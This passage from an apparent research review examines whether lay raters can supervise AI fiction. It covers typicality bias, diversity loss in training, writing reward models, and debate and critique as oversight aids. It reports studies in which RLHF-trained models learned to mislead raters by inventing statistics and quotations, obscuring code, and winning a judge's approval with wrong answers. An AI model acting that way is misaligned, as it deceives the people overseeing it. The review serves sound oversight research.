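where $q$ is how good the answer really is and $b$ is the probability that the base model gives to it. A base model gives ordinary text a high probability, so a positive $\alpha$ means that raters reward ordinariness for its own sake. If training maximises this score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, then among equally good answers the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

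$$b^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose two endings are equally good, and the base model writes a reconciliation 60 per cent of the time and a quarrel 40 per cent of the time. If $\gamma$ is 3, the trained model writes the reconciliation 77 per cent of the time. If $\gamma$ is 10, the figure is 98 per cent. This can happen even if no rater dislikes the quarrel, because a small preference for the familiar is enough to break the tie, and training reinforces that preference in every story.

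Even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' preference for the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect persists as the amount of preference data grows, as one would expect of a bias.

Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, where human raters had scored both answers in each pair as equally correct. The raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. The result is statistically solid, but the more typical answer may also be clearer, which would be a sensible reason to prefer it. Ratings of helpfulness also may not carry over to fiction, since a cliché that does no harm in a helpful answer may spoil a story.

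### Where the variety goes

Zhang and colleagues also followed an openly documented model, Tulu 3, through its training. At each stage, the model wrote several continuations of the same poems, and software measured how much the continuations differed in meaning, from 0 per cent (identical) to 100.

| Stage of training | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 20.8% |
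| After preference training | 10.8% |

Each stage cut diversity roughly in half, but about 70 per cent of the total loss in points came before preference training. Raters' preference for typical writing can therefore explain only part of the loss. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an analysis by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. How much each stage reduces diversity may depend on the model and the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on examples can narrow or widen a model's range, and can correct a model that varies too little.

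Many models write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, a well-known habit that has a source other than raters' choices. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Some of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which a user asks for five responses, each with a probability, instead of one response. They first asked a model in the ordinary way for a story opening with the words "Without a goodbye". In all three examples they print, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, the same opening led to stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

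After preference training, Tulu 3 kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with this technique and about a quarter without it. The model therefore still had much of its variety but had learned not to produce it. People recruited online also rated the stories as more varied with the technique, at 3.06 on a four-point scale compared with 2.74 without it. But another language model judged the stories' quality, so it is unclear whether experts would think the more varied stories are better.

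### Approval without correctness

Sameness is fairly easy to notice in a large sample. More worryingly, training on human judgement may make a model's faults harder for the judges to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this in two tasks where they could check the answers.

Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks, using three rewards meant to imitate human judgement, and compared raters' decisions before and after training. One task used QuALITY, the reading test from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, too little time to read the passage properly. In the other task, a model wrote a program and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

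| Task | Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Imitates judgements of answers to such questions | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Imitates votes on the public site Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in each case, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model whose approval rose by 9.4. After the model was trained on the first reward, raters misjudged its reading answers 58.5 per cent of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

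The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that seemed relevant, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model made fewer of the common errors that raters looked for, and it wrote tangled code that was hard to inspect. Nobody had told either model to mislead. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, made the models more misleading.

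The models had only 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The raters weren't typical lay readers. Most of those on the reading task described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and they lacked time. A reader comparing two 450-word passages can see the full text and still miss a fault for lack of training. Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' ability, so their result can't show whether a lack of training would have the same effect as a lack of time.

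Training on lay choices might first remove the faults that lay readers catch, such as clumsy sentences and obvious contradictions. Unearned endings and morals explained to the reader could remain in smoother prose, and lay readers might trust the result more.

### Reward models built from edits and from votes

Two projects from 2025 built reward models for writing from different people's judgements. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* uses professional writers' corrections to AI-written paragraphs, collected for *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, and the scores the writers gave the paragraphs before and after editing. The method assumes that each edited paragraph is better than the original. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for those they like.

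| | Edit-based model | Vote-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of judgement | Writers trained in creative writing | Reddit users |
| Training data | 1,000 paragraphs, before and after editing | 43,827 pairs of stories |
| Accuracy on its own benchmark | 74% | 78% |
| Readers who tested its choices of new AI text | 9 professional writers | 46 online workers |
| Result | Its favourite had the best average rank | Readers chose its favourite over its least favourite by 57% to 41% |

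The two accuracy figures measure different things, so they aren't comparable. The edit-based model's 74 per cent is an average over five sets of judgements, four by experts and one from crowd votes. The model scored 99.8 per cent on one expert set, but the AI detector Pangram got that set entirely right, so it may only test whether a model can tell AI text from human text. The model averaged about 73 per cent on the other three expert sets.

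It scored 51.0 per cent on the crowd votes, no better than chance. The other systems also did poorly, and the best, OpenAI's o3, reached only about 60 per cent, so these votes are hard to predict. But the result suggests that a score learned from expert edits is almost unrelated to this crowd's preferences. If that held for drafts of fiction, the correlation in the best-of-16 example would be near zero, and picking drafts by crowd vote would neither raise nor lower their quality as judged by experts.

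Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, did worse. One expert set compares passages by award-winning authors with imitations by creative writing students. On this set, Skywork agreed with the expert label only 34 per cent of the time, while random guessing would have agreed about half the time.

Nine expert writers tended to prefer the revisions that the edit-based reward model scored highest. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 50 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and a version of the same model fine-tuned on the professional edits produced 20 revisions of each draft. The writers then ranked the first draft, a random revision from those that outscored it, and the highest-scoring revision. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, respectively, where 1 is best. The random revisions ranked only slightly better than the first drafts, so most of the improvement came from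 selecting revisions with the reward model.

The writers' preferences matched the model's scores 66 per cent of the time overall. An individual writer agreed with the model only 55 per cent of the time when the two scores were within half a point of each other, but 80 per cent of the time when they were more than three points apart. This is encouraging for supervision by experts, but it doesn't solve sandwiching, because the training data consists of expert work.

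### What Reddit votes reward

Fein and colleagues prioritised reducing bias over collecting more data. They paired stories only when the one with more votes had been posted later, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. Winning stories were longer in 65 per cent of pairs, so they also removed pairs until length gave no advantage. Small models trained on two larger but less carefully filtered sets, of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, levelled off at 65 to 70 per cent accuracy. Even with the extra data, one of these models still strongly preferred the longer story.

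In the 50 pairs they read, the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. This is some evidence against the view that lay readers prefer bland writing. People who visit a forum to read stories for pleasure may reward surprise more than people paid to compare two passages do.

In the test on new AI stories, two models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and online workers compared the reward model's top choice with its bottom one. They preferred the top story only 57 per cent of the time, which is a weak result for a comparison between extremes. No experts read these stories, so the test can't show whether the reward model had picked better fiction or more crowd-pleasing fiction.

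The edit-based model did poorly on a later benchmark in *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), where reward models pick the best of four stories. It chose correctly 24.0 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 25. The model was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, so it may not judge whole stories well. The benchmark also reflects a different taste, because four language models voted on most of the correct answers before people checked them.

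Xia and colleagues trained a reward model on about 100,000 pairs and reached 75.0 per cent. About 6,000 of those pairs compare human stories by popularity on a Chinese website. Another 30,000 pair a human original with an AI rewrite and treat the original as better. Xia and colleagues checked that assumption on 20 examples. They also found that existing reward models tend to favour AI stories over human ones, which would make those models poor guides towards human-level fiction.

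### Recent training methods

Several projects from 2026 use language models rather than lay readers to compare stories for training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses Google's Gemini to compare two stories for coherence, imagery, tension and other qualities, and rewards the winner. Lay taste enters only indirectly, through 25,000 highly rated Reddit stories used as examples. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains its reward model largely on pairs where several language models picked the same story as better.

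Agreement among AI judges, like agreement among lay readers, removes noise but leaves any shared bias. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* found that GPT-4o agreed with the expert verdict only 7.5 per cent of the time on the set where Pangram had a perfect score, because it nearly always chose the AI text. The newer o3 agreed 67.7 per cent of the time, so this bias may be shrinking.

Other researchers collect reasons along with choices. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators compare each pair of creative texts and write detailed assessments, and the researchers check whether a reward model's criticisms match the human ones. *EnGRICH* (2026) also trains reward models with human critiques. These critiques make it easier to see when a model has picked the right story for the wrong reason, but annotators can't report faults they didn't notice.

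Expert judgements remain scarce. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) offers 1,800 pairs of creative texts judged by 11 expert annotators, a small fraction of what Reddit provides for free. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a small model with rubrics, or lists of criteria. Three expert annotators made the final comparison on 500 pairs of stories, and any two of them agreed on 77 to 85 per cent.

These are research projects, and companies may train their main products differently. Surge AI sells evaluations by professional writers to developers, so some companies probably pay for expert judgement of fiction.

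### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised the early objection to Cotra's proposal, that projects judged by human feedback alone will produce outputs that only look good. He added that such a failure would make an excellent demonstration, because the outputs would also look good to investors and engineers, who are human too.

Wentworth compared the situation to that of a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law. The lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet owners who know contract law still tend to get better contracts. Wentworth took this as evidence that sandwiching would be hard.

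Cotra agreed that outputs that only look good are a major danger, but she thought nobody knew how hard the problem was, because few people had worked on it. Another participant pointed out that some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a recipe for a room-temperature superconductor either works or doesn't, however persuasive it sounds. Fiction has no such test, so it is a better example of Wentworth's worry than physics.

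Another critic doubted that experts' answers should be the standard. Online workers and experts may disagree on moral questions without either group being mistaken. In that case, a method that turns the workers' answers into the experts' only replaces one set of values with another. The same could be true of literary taste. Wentworth replied that such disagreements matter little for safety compared with the many things that nearly everyone wants and nobody thinks to mention.

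For fiction, the most useful reply is sandwiching, which allows training on lay feedback but has experts measure success. Wen and colleagues discovered their models' false progress through this kind of check, using an answer key in place of experts. Fein and colleagues had no such check, so their 57 per cent could be real progress or the failure Wentworth described. Sandwiching is no longer an adequate reply once no expert can judge the result.

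### What nobody has tested in fiction

None of these projects trained a model on lay readers' choices between stories and then asked experts to compare it with the original. The argument that training on lay preference makes AI fiction worse therefore combines three separate pieces of evidence. Lay readers like some passages that experts reject, training should in theory amplify whatever the highest-scoring texts have in common, and Wen and colleagues observed false progress in reading and programming. Each piece is reasonably well supported, but the combined argument is still a guess for fiction.

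It is also unclear how much raters contributed to the faults that experts have found. Needless exposition might come from the base model, from the example answers, or from raters who enjoyed it. Zhang and colleagues used software to compare diversity at each stage of a model's training, but experts haven't compared stories from each stage. Companies also rarely describe their raters in detail, so the people whose choices shaped GPT-4o may have been quite unlike the lay readers in these studies.

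A cheap experiment could estimate the missing correlation. Researchers would have one model write 16 drafts for each of 100 prompts, and both lay readers and experts would rate all the drafts without seeing the other group's ratings. The drafts with the highest lay scores would need the most expert attention, because training would favour those.

To test the cause, researchers could train three copies of a model, one on lay choices between its drafts, one on expert choices, and one on choices assigned at random. New lay readers and new experts would then compare all three with the original. If the lay-trained copy gained with lay readers and lost with experts, while the randomly trained copy did neither, lay preference would be the likely cause. The researchers should also ask lay readers to mark faults that experts had identified in advance. If these readers found fewer of the same faults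 in the lay-trained copy's stories than in the original's, training would have made the model harder for them to supervise, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

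## Whether help brings lay readers closer to expert judgement

In most of these experiments, lay readers judged fiction without help. No published experiment appears to have helped such readers judge its quality, for example with a critic, a checklist or training, and measured how much closer their judgements came to the experts'. Researchers have helped people answer questions about stories and find faults in summaries, sometimes with large gains, but those tasks have answers that somebody can check.

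### Near misses with fiction

The closest attempt to bring lay readers nearer to expert judgement is probably the early comparison by Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, in which online workers were better at judging a model's stories when they saw human stories alongside them. This help requires good human examples, which supervisors of a superhuman model would lack.

Other studies gave readers of fiction something that might count as help, but had no unaided group to compare them with. Chakrabarty and colleagues made every reader explain each choice, so their data can't show whether explaining improved the choices. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues gave a reading club the same questionnaire they gave literary scholars, but the two groups rated different stories.

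For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), researchers gave 1,170 people instructions, examples or side-by-side comparisons meant to help them recognise text by GPT-3, not judge its quality. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) describes a debate between AI agents, with no lay readers, over the merits and flaws of a piece of writing. The debate produces a training reward for another model.

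### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

Some of the best evidence that help can work comes from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they weren't allowed to read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers. They could support their claims with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In other sessions the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

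The debaters were people, many of them from a university debating team. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after talking to one adviser, although they saw only 3.5 per cent of the story in an average debate. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage: judges were right 78 per cent of the time after a debate and 80 per cent after talking to one adviser.

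Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had better results with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. Human judges scored 60 per cent with no help, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 88 per cent with a debate. The share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{\text{score with help} - \text{score without help}}{\text{expert score} - \text{score without help}}$$

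In an earlier test, people who could read the whole story scored 89 per cent on hard questions of this kind. Measured against that score, debate closed 28 points of a 29-point gap, or 97 per cent. But Khan and colleagues used only questions that all the earlier untimed readers had answered correctly, so the expert score on those questions is probably higher. If it were 100 per cent, debate would have closed 70 per cent of the gap.

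They also found that AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging because training would reward models for persuading the judge.

Help may benefit judges largely by showing them text they couldn't otherwise see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on reading, mathematics, coding and other tasks. Debate did better than a single adviser throughout. But when nothing was hidden from the judges, it had no consistent advantage over letting them answer on their own, and on the reading tasks it did not beat giving the judge the article. Lay readers comparing two 450-word passages can already see the full text, so they may benefit less from this kind of help.

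A judge may also lack knowledge that a debate could supply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants in which people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve with a single adviser. Results for AI judges were mixed.

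Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. But by their own statistical test, a difference of that size could easily be chance. This kind of transfer matters a good deal for fiction, because a reader who stops liking one cliché after hearing an argument about it may not notice the next one.

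*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports tests on code and logic puzzles in which one AI proposed an answer, another criticised it and a weaker AI judged. The results suggest that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three of five combinations of models where the critic helped. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

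It is unclear whether an AI critic of fiction would meet the first condition. Some language models have agreed with expert readers less often than chance, though newer ones seem to do better. Elasky and colleagues describe creative writing as hard to verify and leave open whether their result extends to such domains.

### Critiques that point out faults

An AI critique is closer to what an editor provides. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to find faults in summaries of short stories and articles. People then listed as many faults as they could, either alone or with up to eight AI critiques that they could accept, edit or ignore.

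With the critiques, people found something wrong with 78 per cent of the AI summaries instead of 54 per cent, and the summaries' average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings don't prove that people had become better judges, because indiscriminate criticism would also lower ratings. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent with help. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed.

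That is a real improvement, but readers still missed more than half the planted flaws. The flaws were also mistakes or omissions that anyone could confirm by checking the source.

Later experiments found that people may start to copy the AI's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed fact-checkers different parts of an AI assistant's work on claims where the assistant was unsure. Seeing only its search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on claims the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on claims the AI had got wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy more when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments had no clear effect either way.

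Help can also stop being useful over time. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of fact-checkers, who had more practice by then, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence score now reduced accuracy.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern with 416 raters on questions about facts, reasoning and unsafe AI behaviour. In one form of help, an AI divided each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on questions the AI got wrong when working alone fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The comparison was observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the fall. The fall still matters because these are the questions on which a human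 supervisor is most useful, and it was not visible in the overall accuracy.

### Why quality is harder to check than a plot

Suppose a judge has to answer a QuALITY-style question about why a sailor burned a letter. One debater says he was ashamed of it, and the other says he was protecting his brother. If the second debater can quote a line in which the sailor promises his brother that he will destroy the letter, the judge has a good reason to believe that answer.

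If the question is whether the burning makes a good ending, both debaters may quote the same last line, "He watched until there was nothing left to read." One may call it restrained and the other a stock gesture. The software can confirm that the line is in the story, which neither debater disputes.

Debate should favour the truth if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. It is hard to see how that applies to praise for a weak ending, which may be sincere and which no line in the story contradicts. Even on QuALITY, Michael and colleagues' debaters considered about 10 per cent of the official answers completely arguable, and judges then had to guess what the question writer had in mind. In a dispute about quality, judges might similarly guess what an editor would say without seeing a fault themselves.

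Michael and colleagues also warn that a debater could persuade a judge to frame a question in a way that works against the judge's interests. With fiction, a debater might persuade a reader that good prose is always plain, and win the comparison before either side discussed the passages.

QuALITY judges usually began with no opinion, whereas someone who has just read two stories probably prefers one of them. Debate can be fairly safe for people who already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream views judge claims about COVID-19. After a debate, 8.6 per cent of their judgements changed from right to wrong, compared with 22.9 per cent after hearing one adviser. However, these claims had correct answers, as the QuALITY questions did.

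Like the sailor's motive, some literary faults are easier to check against the text than the quality of the ending is. A critic can prove a contradiction by quoting two sentences. It can make a fair case against needless exposition by quoting the explanation alongside the earlier line that made it unnecessary. Help will probably work better for these faults than for a dull voice or an unearned ending.

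### Why fine-tuning on books is not oversight

Fine-tuning a model on an author's books led experts to favor its writing. This does not solve the problem of supervision by weaker judges, because no lay reader supervised the model and the books are expert work of the kind the sandwiching rules forbid.

The rules allow a language model that has already learned from many published books, including expert writing, because the supervisors must still draw out the good writing without an expert to identify it. Supervisors who choose Han Kang's collected works as the target skip that step.

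Even the prompted passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment relied on expert writing, because the prompt included 20 excerpts from the author's work, so neither condition shows what a model would produce under lay supervision alone.

Fine-tuning on books shows that imitation can work when good examples exist. It also suggests that GPT-4o can write passages experts like. If the same model did worse in an experiment with lay supervision, the supervision would be a more likely cause than a lack of ability.

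Lay readers could choose the training texts themselves without breaking the rules. They would pick from a large set of unsigned stories by untrained writers, with no reviews, prizes or sales figures to guide them. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on those choices and another on stories drawn at random from the same set. If experts preferred the first copy's stories, the lay readers' judgement would have helped.

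### An experiment with short stories

A direct test of help could extend the earlier proposal in which lay readers and experts rate the same drafts:

1. A current model writes eight drafts of a 600-word story for each of 400 prompts. People without literary training write the prompts.
2. Researchers randomly divide lay readers into two groups, and five people from each group rate every draft from 1 to 10. One group works alone. Readers in the other give a first rating, see an AI critique and may then change their rating.
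3. A group of experts rates the same drafts without help.
4. For each prompt, the researchers keep the draft that each group rated highest.
5. A separate panel of experts compares each chosen draft with another draft for the same prompt, picked at random. The panel knows that a model wrote everything, but not which draft is which or who chose it.

A reliable judgement of creativity requires at least five non-expert ratings, according to research cited in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024). A non-expert panel must be blind because the writers interviewed after the experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* began to doubt their criteria once they learned which passages were by AI. If the panel is told that every draft is AI-written, any penalty for AI authorship affects all the drafts equally.

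The critique should quote the lines it objects to without giving a score, since fact-checkers did best with evidence and no verdict. Lay people would have to write the critic's instructions without borrowing the 14 questions from *Art or Artifice?*, because experts devised those. A third lay group should see a plain summary of the same length as the critique, in case the benefit comes from spending longer on each story.

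Suppose the panel prefers the unaided lay readers' choice to the random draft 45 per cent of the time, the helped readers' choice 55 per cent and the experts' choice 70 per cent. Help has then closed 10 of the 25 points between unaided lay readers and experts, or 40 per cent of the gap. With 400 prompts, and three panel members judging each pair and agreeing about as well as Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts did on prompted passages, the margin of error around that 40 per cent runs from about 20 to 60 per cent. With 100 prompts it would run from about 0 to 80 per cent, so a small pilot would provide very little information about how much help narrows the gap.

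Choosing the best of eight drafts exploits the lay readers' weaknesses only mildly. The next step is to train separate copies of the model on the unaided lay, helped lay and expert ratings, and have the panel compare the new stories they write. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did something similar for mathematics, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

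The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap in accuracy between training on the judge's opinion and training on an answer key. That gain was only about 2 percentage points, so researchers should report the raw scores along with the share. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was swayed by length. Lay readers may well have the same weakness, so a word limit seems sensible for fiction too.

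### Checking for deference

Readers could also close the gap by agreeing with the critic every time. Suppose the critic's choice between two drafts matches the panel's in 70 of 100 pairs, and unaided lay readers match the panel half the time. These invented figures show two ways for helped readers to reach 70 per cent:

| Lay readers | Agreement with panel where the critic agrees (70 pairs) | Agreement with panel where the critic disagrees (30 pairs) | Overall |
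|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copying the critic | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Weighing the critique | 80% | 47% | 70% |

Both helped groups have the same overall score, but only the readers who weigh the critique would catch many of the critic's mistakes. Researchers should therefore report the pairs where the critic was wrong separately, as Shi and colleagues did. They should also score the critic alone, to see whether the lay readers add anything. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an AI critic, beat individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

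Greater agreement among helped readers would not by itself show that they had moved closer to expert judgement. In a very small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after seeing the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the ratings towards the middle, even if a middling rating was wrong.

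Some of the critiques should include a confident objection to a sentence that experts consider sound, as in the revision test. A month later, the readers who had help should rate new stories without the critic. If they find more of the faults that experts mark than they did at the start, they have learned something, but if they return to their old ratings, any earlier improvement depended on the critic.

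Help can succeed without closing the whole gap between lay and expert judgement, because part of that gap may be the difference in taste that Marco and colleagues describe. Asking readers to mark faults as well as give ratings would make it easier to tell differences in taste from missed faults.

### A version for novels

A novel of 100,000 words takes about seven hours to read, so lack of time constrains experts as well as lay readers. Debate is also more promising at this length, because debaters can quote passages the judge has not read. If a debate revealed 3.5 per cent of the book, the same share as in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge would read about 3,500 words.

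A model could write 40 novels with four alternative final chapters each. Lay readers would have one hour per book to choose an ending, either by reading whatever they liked or by following a debate with verified quotations. Experts would do the same under both conditions. A separate panel of three experts would read each book in full and rank the endings without knowing what anyone had chosen. That would take at least 840 hours of expert reading, and a sample of 40 books could reveal only large effects.

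Giving some experts the same one hour as the lay readers would separate the effect of too little time from that of too little training. If these experts chose as badly as the lay readers, but debate brought both groups closer to the panel, the main problem would be lack of time. If the experts chose much better, training would matter even when nobody could read the whole book.

The judges should also answer factual questions, such as whether an ending accounts for a letter that disappeared in chapter 2. Debate will probably help more with these questions than with the choice of ending, and it may not help at all with pacing. A debater can prove that chapter 12 repeats a scene from chapter 7, but a judge who has read only two paragraphs of each chapter won't have experienced the repetition as boring.
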